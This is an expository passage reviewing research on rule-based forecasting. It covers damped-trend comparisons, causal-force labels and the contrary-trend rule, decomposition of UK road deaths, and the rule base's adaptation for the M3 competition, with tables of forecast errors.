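Gardner also used some judgment, removing irrelevant early years from 16 of the 126 series after looking at graphs of the fitting periods. In nine of them, the first one or two observations were much smaller than the rest. In the other seven, large early jumps distorted the starting trend. The 1992 rule base also deletes irrelevant early years, so Gardner's trimming did not give him an unusual advantage.

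This table compares his MdAPEs with those of the two rule-based systems on the same 90 validation series.

| Forecast | Damped trend | 1992 rule base | Vokurka's program | Vokurka's program, with human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead, set 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 year ahead, set 2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 1 year ahead, set 3 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 year ahead, all 90 series | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
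| 6 years ahead, set 1 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 22.4 | 22.5 |
| 6 years ahead, set 2 | 16.1 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| 6 years ahead, set 3 | 12.8 | 14.2 | 14.5 | 11.6 |
| 6 years ahead, all 90 series | 14.8 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 15.5 |

One year ahead, the damped trend, a single model, had an error 7% lower than that of the 99 rules, but six years ahead its error was 24% higher. The rule base's long-range lead came from the first two sets. In the third set, the only one that tested the published rules, the damped trend was more accurate at six years. Across all six years in that set, the median errors were similar, at 8.9% for the damped trend and 8.7% for the rule base, while the damped trend's mean error was lower, at 13.3% against 15.0%.

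Gardner concluded that it was hard to argue that either rule-based system was consistently more accurate than the damped trend, which is far simpler to run and understand. He allowed that the damped trend might be better for short-term forecasts and the 1992 rule base for long-term ones.

He could not test whether any of these differences were statistically significant, because a matched-pairs test needs both methods' errors on each series and he had only the published medians for the rule-based systems. A gap between 14.8% and 11.9% could come from a small advantage on most series or from a few series near the middle of the ranking. The averages for all 90 series add another uncertainty, because an average of three medians can differ substantially from the median of all the errors.

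At the referees' request, Gardner also reported how his fitting choices affected accuracy on all 126 series. Trimming made little difference. With the outlier step, it lowered the one-year error from 2.7% to 2.6% and the six-year error from 15.3% to 14.8%. The outlier step mattered more at one year, where it lowered the error from 3.3% to 2.7% on untrimmed data, so the damped trend's narrow one-year lead over the rule base probably depended on this step. But the step raised the median error over all six years together, and Gardner decided in retrospect that it had been a poor choice for these data. He kept it in the main comparison because he had chosen it beforehand.

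Fitting by absolute rather than squared errors lowered the median error over all six years by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. Gardner wrote that absolute errors were better at every horizon, but his table contains small exceptions. On the raw data, for instance, fitting by squared errors gave the lower six-year median, 15.4% against 15.9%.

### The ill-behaved series

Gardner attributed much of the variation between validation sets to a few series whose patterns changed after the fitting period. He plotted eight of them, two from the first set and six from the second. Five contained a cycle or an abrupt reversal, and three grew at a very different rate than before. One series rose by 47% over the first five forecast years and then fell by 75% in the sixth, which no time-series model could have anticipated.

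The worst case for the damped trend was series 5, the General Motors sales that Collopy and Armstrong had used to illustrate their rules. Sales had fallen by 10% over the last six years of the fitting period, so the damped trend projected a further decline. Sales then more than doubled (Gardner puts the growth at 250%). The fitting period ended in a year when a strike cut sales by 20%, and adding those sales back turns the 10% fall into a rise of roughly 12%. A forecaster who knew about the strike therefore had good reason to expect growth, but the raw data provided no basis for a fitted model to project it.

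Gardner recalculated his medians without the eight series. In the first set, dropping two series lowered the damped trend's median six-year error from 16.9% to 12.3%, slightly below the rule base's 13.0% on all 18. The rule base's error on the remaining 16 is unknown, so this does not show that the damped trend was better on them. A median of 18 errors is also fragile. For this one to fall so far when two large errors were removed, the eighth and tenth smallest errors must have been about 9 percentage points apart.

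In the second set, where the rule base had its largest lead, the ill-behaved series account for almost none of the lead at six years. Dropping all six lowered the damped trend's error only from 16.1% to 15.9%, while the rule base had scored 9.1% with them included. Gardner noted that the last forecast year was often out of line with the years before it and fell back toward the long-term trend. That explains why the six-year error hardly changed, but not the gap between the two methods.

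Functional form may be part of the answer. Collopy and Armstrong classed 83% of the series as multiplicative and projected those in percentages. Gardner's model adds a shrinking amount each year, so it projects less growth over six years. Collopy and Armstrong also found that judging the form themselves gave more accurate forecasts than choosing the form that best fitted the history. Nobody in this exchange tested a damped trend on the logarithms of the multiplicative series, which would have separated the value of the rules from the value of the choice of functional form.

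### Two different equal-weights benchmarks

The papers report different accuracy for the equal-weights combination. On the third validation set, its one-year-ahead MdAPE is 4.3% in the handbook chapter and 7.1% in Gardner's table. The random walk's errors are identical in both tables, so the series and the held-back years must be the same. The two combinations probably averaged different methods. Armstrong and colleagues used the M-competition's combination of smoothing methods, whereas Gardner lists his figure with the results from Vokurka and colleagues, who used a different set of methods.

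The choice of benchmark changes the size of the one-year gains. Over the 90 series, the rule base's error of 3.0% is 13% lower than that of the M-competition's combination, but 57% lower than the 6.9% in Gardner's table. The program by Vokurka and colleagues has a one-year error of 3.6%, which is about half of 6.9% but slightly worse than the 3.5% for the M-competition's combination. Six years ahead, the two benchmarks have similar errors (20.7% and 21.3%), so the long-range results hold against either benchmark.

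### The reply and the corrected rules

Gardner proposed adding the damped trend to the rule base, perhaps in place of Holt's or Brown's method. In 2001, Armstrong and colleagues agreed in a single sentence that the damped trend "might make a useful addition." They also cited evidence that combining at least five methods helps. But their accuracy table compared the rule base only with the random walk, the typical method and equal weights. It omitted the damped trend, the rule base's strongest rival on these data.

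Later versions took up only half of Gardner's suggestion. Adya and Lusk (2013), in *Rule Based Forecasting [RBF]*, describe a simplified system that drops Brown's method and keeps the random walk, the fitted line and Holt's method, but has no damped-trend component. Adding one would also have required changes to the original rules, which already damped the long-range trend.

Correcting the ten faulty rules listed in *Corrections to rule-based forecasting* barely changed the results, although Armstrong and colleagues report small improvements. Some of the rules rarely apply, and others change a weight by only a few percentage points.

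Adya and Lusk then tried using far fewer rules. Each picked about 15 that they considered essential, and after comparing lists and consulting one of the original authors, they settled on 12, including rule 40, which covers unknown causal forces. People who applied the short list by hand were about as accurate as people who had applied the longer one, with no statistically significant difference. Lusk, Balhadjali and Matzner, in *A test of a minimalist rule-based forecasting system*, gave an even simpler scheme to non-experts and found some improvement over forecasts drawn by eye.

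## The rule against extrapolating contrary trends

The 1992 accuracy tests scored all 99 rules together, although only 23 of them use causal forces. In their 1993 paper, Armstrong and Collopy measured what the causal-force labels added by running the rule base twice on the 104 M-competition series they had been able to label, once with the labels and once with every series marked unknown.

### The rule base with and without labels

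| Series | Horizon | MdAPE without labels | MdAPE with labels | GMRAE without labels | GMRAE with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 104 | 1 year | 2.98 | 2.85 | 0.514 | 0.501 |
| All 104 | 6 years | 14.26 | 12.53 | 0.479 | 0.409 |
| 79 with clear forces | 1 year | 2.88 | 2.85 | 0.466 | 0.443 |
| 79 with clear forces | 6 years | 14.34 | 12.28 | 0.419 | 0.328 |
| 25 with unclear forces | 1 year | 3.52 | 3.36 | 0.692 | 0.740 |
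| 25 with unclear forces | 6 years | 13.03 | 13.93 | 0.708 | 0.814 |

The labels lowered the MdAPE by about 4% one year ahead and 12% six years ahead. The authors had expected a larger effect at long horizons, where causal forces have more time to act.

The six-year gain came entirely from the 79 series with clear forces, where the MdAPE fell by 14% and the GMRAE by 22%. The paper also scored the six years together, and on the 25 series with unclear forces, the labels raised four of its six error measures. The difference on those 25 series was not statistically significant, and the paper advised forecasters not to use a label when the forces are unclear.

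The one-year gain is less secure. On the clear series, the MdAPE fell only from 2.88% to 2.85%, so the 4% gain probably depends heavily on a few series near the middle of the ranking.

Even without labels, the rule base was more accurate than equal weights on these 104 series, with an MdAPE of 2.98% against 3.47% at one year and 14.26% against 19.6% at six years. The labels widened the six-year lead from 5.3 to 7.1 percentage points, so they account for about a quarter of the larger lead. The rule base did no better than equal weights on the 22 unlabeled series. Since the rules can evidently help without a label, those series may have been harder to forecast.

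The comparison is probably biased slightly in favor of the labels, because the authors had tuned the rules on most of these series with the labels in use.

### When the trend and the force already agree

In 84 of the 104 series, the recent trend ran in the direction of the causal force. In these cases, the label does not help a forecaster who uses only Holt's method, because the method projects the full trend with or without it.

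In the rule base, the growth label makes the forecast less conservative. For the simplified series that rises steadily by 10 units a year, the forecast rises by 58 units over six years with the label. If the force is unknown, the rules put 5% of the weight on the random walk and damp the long-range trend by about 8% a year, so the forecast rises by 48 units.

Much of the gain on the clear series must have come from this extra confidence, since the great majority were rising series labeled "growth." The gain is therefore hard to credit to the forecasters' knowledge of each subject. Someone who knew only that economic series tend to rise could have labeled every series "growth" and might have done nearly as well, but Armstrong and Collopy did not test this.

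The principle is sensible. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, apply it to Moore's Law, the doubling of computer performance roughly every two years. They argue that damping such a trend is cautious only if there is strong evidence that the forces behind it have changed.

### The one-line rule

A label can change a forecast much more when the trend is contrary to the causal force. For these cases, Armstrong and Collopy proposed ignoring the trend and forecasting the last observed value, which requires no rule base. This discounts the trend much more than the 99 rules do, since they give the random walk only 15% of the short-range weight even when both trends are contrary.

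If sales of a growing product have dipped and Holt's method projects a further fall, the rule replaces that projection with a flat forecast, not a rising one.

To test the rule, the authors sorted the 126 M-competition series by whether Holt's estimate of the recent trend agreed with the label, then compared Holt's method with the random walk in each group. The table shows the GMRAE of Holt's method, so a value above 1 means the random walk was more accurate.

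| Group | Series | 1 year ahead | 6 years ahead | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Force unknown | 22 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Contrary | 20 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

Where the force was unknown, the two methods were expected to be about equally accurate, but the error of Holt's method over the six years was a third lower. Not knowing the force is therefore a poor reason to drop a trend.

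On the 20 contrary series, Holt's method had an MdAPE of 8.3% one year ahead, compared with 6.8% for the random walk. Six years ahead, the figures were 19.9% and 11.9%. The random walk therefore reduced the error by 18% and 40%, as the paper's abstract reports.

The six-year GMRAE of 0.90 conflicts with this, because it means Holt's method was slightly more accurate than the random walk. The two measures can rank the methods differently because the GMRAE compares their errors on each series, while the MdAPE compares each method's median error, and the two medians may come from different series.

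Suppose the random walk misses three series by 4%, 12% and 40%, and Holt's method misses them by 2%, 20% and 20%. The random walk has the lower MdAPE, 12% compared with 20%, but Holt's error is half the random walk's on two of the three series, and its GMRAE is 0.75.

With only 20 series, the GMRAE is the more reliable measure. Both measures show that the rule clearly helped at one year, but its effect at six years on these series is unclear. The paper reports the 0.90 in a table but does not discuss it.

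### Four more data sets

Armstrong and Collopy then applied the rule to four other collections. They decided differently in each case which forecasts were contrary:

- **US Navy personnel:** quarterly numbers in nine pay grades. The authors treated these as inventories with opposing forces, so they counted every forecast as contrary.
- **Chinese epidemics:** annual data on ten diseases. A forecast was contrary if the series had begun to slow or turn down, which was true at 74% of the starting points.
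- **Unit product sales:** annual sales of consumer products, limited to those with clear forces. The authors labeled them as they had the M-competition series, and 24% of the starting points were contrary.
- **Weatherhead:** 22 annual economic and demographic series, named after the business school where Collopy worked. Here 18% of the starting points were contrary.

They fitted Holt's method to the early part of each series, made forecasts, then moved the starting point forward one period and repeated the process. The long horizon was six years for the annual data and 18 quarters for the Navy data. The table gives the MdAPEs for the contrary forecasts, with the M-competition series for comparison.

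| Data set | Forecasts, one period ahead | Holt's | Random walk | Forecasts, long horizon | Holt's | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-competition | 20 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 20 | 19.9 | 11.9 |
| Navy personnel | 688 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 535 | 20.1 | 12.8 |
| Chinese epidemics | 121 | 27.7 | 25.0 | 95 | 133.0 | 71.8 |
| Unit product sales | 60 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 32 | 28.1 | 18.0 |
| Weatherhead | 74 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 61 | 35.6 | 16.2 |

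The random walk was more accurate in all eight new comparisons, each at p < 0.001. Averaged over the four new sets, its error was 17% lower one period ahead and 43% lower at the long horizon.

The Navy data supplied 688 of the 943 one-period forecasts. The authors counted all 688 as contrary, so the label did not identify when Holt's method would fail. The result shows only that a random walk beat Holt's on nine Navy series. The authors expected other forces, such as growth, to affect personnel numbers at times, but had no information about them.

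Leaving out the Navy data changes the average reductions only to about 16% and 46%, because each data set counts equally. But it cuts the number of one-period forecasts to 255, and 121 of those concern epidemics, where the shape of the curve determined which trends were contrary. Only the other 134, from the product and Weatherhead data, tested the rule as a forecaster would use it, with a label based on knowledge of the subject.

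The p-values also overstate the strength of the evidence. Forecasts of the same series from consecutive years share most of their data and often miss in the same direction, so they are not independent tests.

Another gap is that the paper reports results for the four new sets only where the trend was contrary. If the random walk also beat Holt's method on the consistent forecasts, it would mean that trends in these data are unreliable whatever their label. The M-competition comparison does include the consistent series, and Holt's method was far better on those.

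### The choice of Holt's method as the rival

Some of the product sales series had only six observations for fitting Holt's method, and a trend estimated from six points can be badly wrong. A random walk will often beat a forecast that extrapolates such a trend, whether or not the forecaster understands the market.

A damped trend would have been a harder test of the rule. Gardner and McKenzie had published the method eight years earlier, and Gardner later found it competitive with the entire rule base. When the data are noisy or the trend is erratic, fitting the model usually gives a low damping factor, so the forecast flattens without a causal-force label.

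Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, reports that he and McKenzie fitted the damped trend model to the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, a successor to the M-competition. The fitted model had some damping in 84% of the series, and in about half of those the projected trend was negligible. Some of the 20 contrary M-competition series might well have received nearly flat forecasts in the same way.

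Armstrong and Collopy did not include a damped trend, so their gains of 17% and 43% are over a method that never moderates its trend. The gain over a good automatic method is probably smaller, though a damped trend cannot account for information missing from the data, such as a new law or a rival product.

### The gain across a whole set of forecasts

The rule applies only to contrary trends, so it improves a company's forecasts as a whole much less than it improves the contrary ones. Armstrong and Collopy estimated the overall effect for the three economic data sets (the M-competition, the product sales and Weatherhead), where about 20% of the forecasts were contrary. An 18% reduction in error on the contrary forecasts one period ahead comes to 3.6% overall, and a 44% reduction six years ahead comes to 8.8%.

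These figures are rough because medians do not combine in this way, and they share the weaknesses of the comparison with Holt's method. The authors noted that averaging two extrapolation methods reduces error by about 7%, a similar gain that requires no labels. But the two steps can be used together, and labeling a series is quick.

### Which way the forecasts miss

If a causal force acts on a contrary series, the actual values should differ from the forecast in the direction of the force. Armstrong and Collopy (2001), in *Identification of Asymmetric Prediction Intervals through Causal Forces*, tested this on 18 M-competition series and the 26 original Weatherhead series. They made forecasts with Holt's method and compared them with the actual values on a logarithmic scale.

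Among 671 contrary forecasts from 20 series, 81% of the errors were in the direction of the force. This share rose from 69% one year ahead to 89% six years ahead. Across all horizons, the share was 85% for series with growth or decay forces and 71% for those with opposing forces. When the label was growth but Holt's method projected a fall, the median forecast was 20% too low.

A contrary trend points away from the force by definition. If Holt's method overshoots such trends, the actual values will land on the force's side of its forecasts even if the labels have no value. In a partial check, replacing Holt's forecasts with random-walk forecasts for the 225 contrary cases from the M-competition made the errors only slightly more symmetric. A random-walk forecast has no trend to overshoot, so the series do seem to have moved in the direction of the force.

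That is the paper's best evidence that labels carry information about the future, but it is limited because 162 of the 225 forecasts came from two series with opposing forces. The result also implies that the random walk is too conservative for contrary series, because it leaves out the movement the forecaster expects.

For contrary series with growth forces, the authors suggested keeping the flat forecast but shifting its prediction interval, the range meant to contain the actual value 95% of the time, up by about 20%. In their example, French car production, the actual values rose above the upper limit of the usual interval, but the shifted interval would have contained them all. They left it to later research to test whether such shifts improve intervals in general.

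### A bet on metal prices

Armstrong and colleagues used a more famous example in their 2001 handbook chapter. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that the real price of any natural resource would not rise. The ecologist Paul Ehrlich accepted and chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten for a ten-year bet. The metals' prices had recently been rising, but their long-run trend was down.

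The chapter labels the causal forces on the metals' prices as decay because of better prospecting and extraction, cheaper energy and transport, substitutes and freer trade. Holt's method projected sharp rises for all five metals. The rule-based forecasts rose at first, then turned down as the long-range model received more weight. Simon won the bet and was right about the direction of all five prices.

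The example shows how the label can be used to choose between short-run and long-run trends that conflict. It is a weak test because the authors already knew the outcome when they made the forecasts, and five metals over the same decade are far from independent cases.

### The Golden Rule papers and their critics

In their 2015 paper, Armstrong and colleagues made the contrary-trend rule one of 28 guidelines for conservative forecasting, by which they mean forecasting in line with everything known about the situation and the methods. They recommend damping the trend heavily toward the no-change forecast. To choose the causal-force label, the forecaster should consult at least three experts and take the majority view.

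The paper credits the guideline with a 31% reduction in error. This figure comes from a single study, the 1993 paper, and is an average over short and long horizons on contrary series only. A literature search and written inquiries to the cited researchers, 84% of whom replied, found no other test of the rule. For damping trends in unstable series, the average reduction was 12% across eight papers.

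Gardner agreed that forecasters should be careful with contrary series but doubted that they could follow the guideline. The guideline assumes that they can predict a change in causal forces or detect it as it happens. They must also decide how long a trend may run against the label before they accept the trend as the new normal.

Suppose a product sells 100,000 units and sales are falling by 5,000 a year, while its label is still growth. If the fall is temporary, the flat forecast is much better than the trend. If a better product has arrived, sales will fall to 70,000 in six years, and the flat forecast will be 30,000 too high. The rule ignores the falling sales, which are the first sign that the label is out of date.

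The 1993 tests partly address this objection. In every data set except the epidemics, each series kept the same label throughout, and the rule still helped on average. Any harm from outdated labels was therefore too small to cancel the gain in those data. But the average does not help a forecaster decide about one product whose sales have fallen for four years.

Gardner's remedy is to fit a damped trend first and use it as the benchmark for any judgment about causal forces. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, support that benchmark with a comparison on 998 monthly M3 series, in which a damped trend applied to seasonally adjusted data was the most accurate method. They used no causal-force labels, so they did not test the contrary-trend rule, but they called the evidence for many of the 28 guidelines slight and the claimed error reductions highly uncertain.

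Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, defended the contrary-trend guideline by citing five comparative studies with an overall error reduction of 31%. The number of studies matches the number of data sets in the 1993 paper, which their checklist counts as a single study. They agreed with Gardner that researchers should define the conditions for damping more closely, but saw no reason to wait for that work before using the guidelines. They did not address how long a forecaster should trust the label over the trend, which Gardner had also asked.

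## UK road deaths and other series with conflicting forces

Some series do not fit any of the six labels well, because strong forces push them in opposite directions. One example is deaths on UK roads after the Second World War. People drove more every year, which pushed deaths up, while safety improvements pushed them down. Under the 1992 instructions, a forecaster would have to label the series "unknown" despite knowing which way each force pushes.

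Armstrong and colleagues split such a series into parts that each have a single force:

deaths = vehicle-kilometers driven × deaths per vehicle-kilometer

Traffic volume gets the growth label and the death rate gets the decay label. If each trend matches its label, both are consistent series, and the forecaster can project each trend nearly in full. In this method, called decomposition by causal forces, the forecaster then multiplies the two forecasts to get a forecast of deaths.

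Road deaths equal traffic multiplied by deaths per mile by definition, because traffic cancels out. Highways Magazine reports that road deaths in Great Britain fell by 1% in 2024, while deaths per billion vehicle miles fell by 3%, to 4.7. Traffic must therefore have grown by about 2%, since 1.02 × 0.97 is roughly 0.99.

### What the split adds to a direct forecast

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the method with two ten-year forecasts of UK road deaths made from 1967. One extrapolated deaths directly, and the other combined separate forecasts of traffic and the death rate. The combined forecast was more accurate, but they show this only in a chart, without a numerical error measure, and it is a single example chosen for illustration.

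Splitting a series can improve the forecast only if the forecaster treats the parts differently, for example by giving them different functional forms, smoothing weights or amounts of damping. If a forecaster takes logarithms of deaths, traffic and the death rate and fits a straight line to each, the slope for deaths equals the sum of the other two slopes, so the recombined forecast is identical to the direct one.

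As an invented example, suppose traffic starts at 100 units and grows by 8 units a year, while the death rate falls by 4% a year.

| Year | Traffic | Deaths per unit of traffic | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 5 | 140 | 0.82 | 114 |
| 10 | 180 | 0.66 | 120 |
| 15 | 220 | 0.54 | 119 |
| 20 | 260 | 0.44 | 115 |

Deaths peak in year 12 and then fall, although the trends in traffic and the death rate stay the same. Traffic grows by 8 units a year, which is 8% of the total in year 0 but only about 4% by year 12. From then on, traffic growth is too small to offset the falling death rate.

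A forecaster in year 5 who fits a straight line to deaths gets 143 for year 15, which is 20% too high. Forecasting traffic and the death rate separately gives the right answer, provided the forecaster assumes that traffic changes by a constant amount each year and the death rate by a constant percentage. A damped trend would also do well here, giving about 124, because the yearly rise in deaths has been shrinking steadily. In real data, random variation can hide that shrinkage.

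The split also lets a forecaster revise one label at a time. BITRE, the Australian government's transport research bureau, forecast that death rates per vehicle-kilometer would stay flat unless new safety measures came in, while traffic kept growing. The decay force on the death rate had ended but the growth force on traffic had not, so the bureau expected deaths to rise.

Road-safety researchers use the same formula without causal-force labels. *Latent risk and trend models for the evolution of annual fatality numbers* (2014) applies it to 30 European countries, modeling deaths as the product of a trend in traffic exposure and a trend in risk. It estimates the two trends together instead of forecasting each separately.

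### How errors multiply and cancel

If the traffic forecast is too high by a fraction *a* and the death-rate forecast by a fraction *b*, the forecast of deaths is too high by

(1 + a)(1 + b) − 1 = a + b + ab

If the forecasts of both parts are 20% too high, the forecast of deaths is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The handbook chapter gives this example but describes it as a 20% increase in the error of each part. The arithmetic does not work for an error that grows by a fifth, say from 10% to 12%.

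Errors in opposite directions offset each other. If the traffic forecast is 20% too high and the death rate forecast is 20% too low, the forecast of deaths is only 4% too low, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Some of this cancellation is automatic. If the official statistics overstate traffic by 5% every year, they also understate the death rate by nearly 5%, and the two errors cancel when the forecaster multiplies traffic by the death rate.

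A shared cause can push both errors in the same direction. BITRE lists periods of economic uncertainty among the major past influences that reduced Australia's road toll, along with seat belts, random breath tests and speed cameras. A recession also tends to hold back traffic, so a forecaster who did not expect one could overestimate both parts. TRL, a British transport research organization, bases its casualty forecasts on scenarios of future traffic. It reported that road deaths fell 14% from 2007 to 2008 and fell again in 2009. Britain was in recession in both years, though the recession may not explain the whole fall.

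If the errors in the two parts are unrelated, they partly offset each other on average. Two parts with typical errors of 10% then give a product with a typical error of about 14% (the square root of 10² + 10²). For the product to match a direct forecast with a typical error of 10%, each part would need a typical error of about 7%.

The parts of a forecast can also be added instead of multiplied, as when a company forecasts sales by region. If every regional forecast is 20% too high, the total is only 20% too high. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of time-series by level and change*, tested an additive split on US hotel and motel sales from 1965 to 1970. They separated the current level of sales from the future change because the government's first estimate of a year's sales was often wrong. The first estimate for 1968 was $7.3 billion, while a later figure was $6.5 billion.

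The first estimates missed the final ones by 10.5% on average. Averaging them with estimates from an econometric model reduced the error to 4.4%. Starting from the averaged level reduced forecast error by 29% when a second econometric model projected the change, and by 45% when an extrapolation did. Within each comparison, the forecasts differed only in their starting level, so the gain comes from a better starting figure, which a forecaster could use without splitting anything else. The test also covered only one industry, with 28 overlapping forecasts.

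### Testing the parts before splitting

Because errors can multiply, Armstrong and colleagues advise splitting a series only if the forecaster can predict each part as well as the whole. An ex ante test can check this. With UK data up to 1967, a forecaster could fit the methods to the years up to 1960, forecast 1961 to 1967, and compare the errors for traffic, the death rate and deaths. Errors of 4%, 5% and 9%, respectively, would favor the split, but a 15% error for the death rate would favor forecasting deaths directly. If the history is too short for this test, the past variability of each part can serve as a rough substitute.

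Collopy and Armstrong tried this check in 1996 on UK road deaths, injuries and accidents. They made forecasts from successive starting years, as in the tests of contrary series. The handbook chapter reports the results:

| Result of the check | Forecasts | Effect of splitting on error |
|---|---|---|
| Split recommended | 150 | 16% lower |
| Split not recommended | 75 | 42% higher |

The check mattered more than the split. If the direct forecasts were about equally accurate in both groups, splitting every series would have raised the average error by about 3%, while splitting only where the check recommended it would have lowered it by about 11%. On these figures, a forecaster who splits without checking needs to be right about 72% of the time to avoid raising the average error.

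The 225 forecasts are much weaker evidence than 225 independent forecasts would be, because they come from only three series. If the series were equally long, each would have 75 forecasts. Twelve consecutive starting years, with forecasts up to ten years ahead, produce exactly 75 if the data end ten years after the third starting year. So the check probably approved two series and rejected one, and its success amounts to three correct decisions. The series also cover the same roads and use the same traffic figures, so an unexpected change in traffic would affect all three.

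The rule that each part must be as predictable as the whole is also too lenient in some cases. If the whole and both parts each have an error of 10%, and the errors in the parts are unrelated, the series passes the check, but the recombined forecast is off by about 14%. Scoring the recombined forecast on the held-back years would avoid this problem, because that score reflects whether the errors compound or cancel.

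### Twelve series and four conditions

Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, extended the test to 12 annual series on automobile accidents, airline accidents, personal computer sales, airline revenues and cigarette production. The series covered 16 to 56 years. In each of these subjects, a forecaster could separate the conflicting forces. The splits in the table are illustrations.

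| Subject | Part that tends to grow | Part that tends to shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile accidents | Distance driven | Accidents per kilometer |
| Airline accidents | Number of flights | Accidents per flight |
| Personal computer sales, in dollars | Units sold | Price per unit |
| Airline revenues, adjusted for inflation | Distance passengers fly | Fare per kilometer |
| Cigarette production | Number of adults | Cigarettes per adult |

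Many other quantities are products of this kind, including the compute used to train an AI model and the money spent on AI.

The published abstract of *Decomposition by causal forces* gives four conditions under which the three authors expected a split to help:

- Uncertainty about the series is high.
- The forecaster knows enough about the subject to split the series into two or more parts with different causal forces.
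- Those forces imply trends in different directions.
- The forecaster can predict each part more accurately than the whole.

If the whole series is easy to forecast, there is little error to remove. If the forces on both parts point up, the growth label already suits the whole series. The last condition is stricter than the handbook chapter's, which requires only that each part be as predictable as the whole.

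Another version of the abstract lists only two conditions, assumes high uncertainty, and requires "relatively accurate" forecasts of each part. Both versions report the same results, so the difference in wording evidently did not affect which series counted as suitable. It does leave some doubt about how precisely the authors had defined the conditions before they saw the forecast errors.

The test covered 800 forecasts, from one to ten years ahead. Splitting reduced the MdAPE by more than half on the nine series that met the conditions completely or partly. It had little effect on the three that did not.

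A cut of more than half is far larger than the 16% in the UK test. The 12 series probably include the earlier UK ones, in which case part of the evidence is not new. The long series also contribute many more forecasts than the short ones, because a 56-year history allows dozens of starting years and a 16-year history allows only a few. The pooled result therefore probably depends heavily on highway safety.

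Comparing nine series with three is not enough to show that the conditions separate good splits from bad ones. The nine include both full and partial matches, so the results do not show which conditions matter or how many a series needs to meet. Where the conditions failed, splitting had little effect on three series in 2005 but gave a 42% higher error on the 75 UK forecasts, so the 2005 result does not show that an unsuitable split is harmless.

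The comparison with the direct forecast may also overstate the benefit of splitting the series. When two conflicting forces nearly balance, the series moves little, and a random walk can be hard to beat. A direct forecast that extrapolates a trend from such a series may be so poor that many alternatives would improve on it.

Still, the 2005 result agrees with other research on decomposition. Tessier and Armstrong cite a review in the 2015 Golden Rule paper that found 16 earlier studies of various kinds of decomposition. All 16 found that it improved accuracy, and the average error reduction was 35% in the eight that measured it. However, researchers usually test decomposition on series they expect it to suit, so the reduction would probably be smaller on whatever series a company needs to forecast.

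## The M3 competition, entered without causal labels

Labeling a series with its causal forces, or splitting it by them, takes knowledge of the subject, and forecasters in the M3 competition had almost none. Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon organized M3 as a larger successor to the M-competition and published the results in *The M3-Competition* (2000). The competition covered 3,003 series: 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 at other intervals. Entrants received the histories and forecast six years ahead for the yearly series, eight quarters for the quarterly and eighteen months for the monthly.

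According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*, the organizers wanted to repeat and extend the earlier competitions with more methods, participants (especially neural-network researchers) and series. The rule base could therefore be tested on five times as many annual series as in 1992, and for the first time on quarterly and monthly data.

### Why every series got the "unknown" label

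The organizers gave little information about what the series measured. Adya and colleagues note that several were described only as "Sales", which could refer to a firm's new flagship product or one it was about to discontinue. The team coded the causal force as unknown for all 3,003 series. They expected this to reduce accuracy because they had developed and tuned the rules on series whose forces they could mostly identify.

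Judging the other features by hand would have taken too long. The team estimated that two experts would need five minutes per series to code ten features and settle their disagreements, or more than 200 hours for the whole competition, so they used the automatic detection they had already tried on the M-competition series for six of the ten. To find a change in the basic trend, for example, the program compared the slopes of different parts of the history.

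### From 99 rules to 64

The team also dropped Brown's method, because 34 of the rules did nothing except set its smoothing weights. Holt's method took over its share of the combination, so the short-range trend now started from 80% Holt's and 20% fitted line. (Taking 34 from 99 leaves 65 rules. The team reported 64 without explaining the difference.)

They checked the effect on the 36 series of the third validation set from 1992:

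| Method | GMRAE, 1 year | GMRAE, 6 years | MdAPE, 1 year | MdAPE, 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Equal weights | 0.88 | 0.74 | 4.9 | 19.3 |
| Rule base with Brown's | 0.49 | 0.46 | 2.5 | 12.9 |
| Rule base without Brown's | 0.66 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 13.9 |

The team described the loss as slight, which is fair for the MdAPE. It rose by 14% at one year and 8% at six, but fell over the six years taken together. The GMRAE, which is more dependable on so few series, rose by 35% at one year and 22% at six. The shorter rule base still beat equal weights comfortably. These were M-competition series, for which the team already had causal-force labels and presumably used them, so the table doesn't show how the 64 rules perform without labels.

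### Damping an unlabeled trend by 40%

Three rules apply when the force is unknown. Rules 40 and 76 move weight to the random walk in the short-range and long-range trends, and rule 89 damps the long-range trend. The team tried different settings on some M3 series and checked the changes on held-out observations. Rule 89 produced the largest improvement. For annual data, they raised its damping from 5% to 40% a year.

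Damping the trend by 40% a year instead of 5% drastically changes the forecast. Suppose the long-range trend is 10 units a year and no other damping applies. At 5%, the long-range model projects a rise of 53 units over six years. At 40%, the yearly steps are 10, 6, 3.6, 2.2, 1.3 and 0.8, for a total of 24, and the rise can never exceed 25 however long the forecast runs. In a standard damped-trend model, 40% damping would correspond to a φ of 0.6, far below the usual range of 0.8 to 0.98.

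The final forecast also includes the short-range model, which the rules do not damp. The next table shows how far the forecast rises above the current level, assuming that the M3 version kept the 1992 formula for blending the two models and the 5-point shifts in rules 40 and 76. It uses the simplified series from the earlier examples, in which every method estimates a rise of 10 units a year and the R² is 0.9.

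| Rules and label | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 1992 rules | 10.0 | 29.8 | 48.9 | 58.0 |
| Unknown, 1992 rules | 9.5 | 27.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| Unknown, M3 rules | 9.5 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 27.2 |

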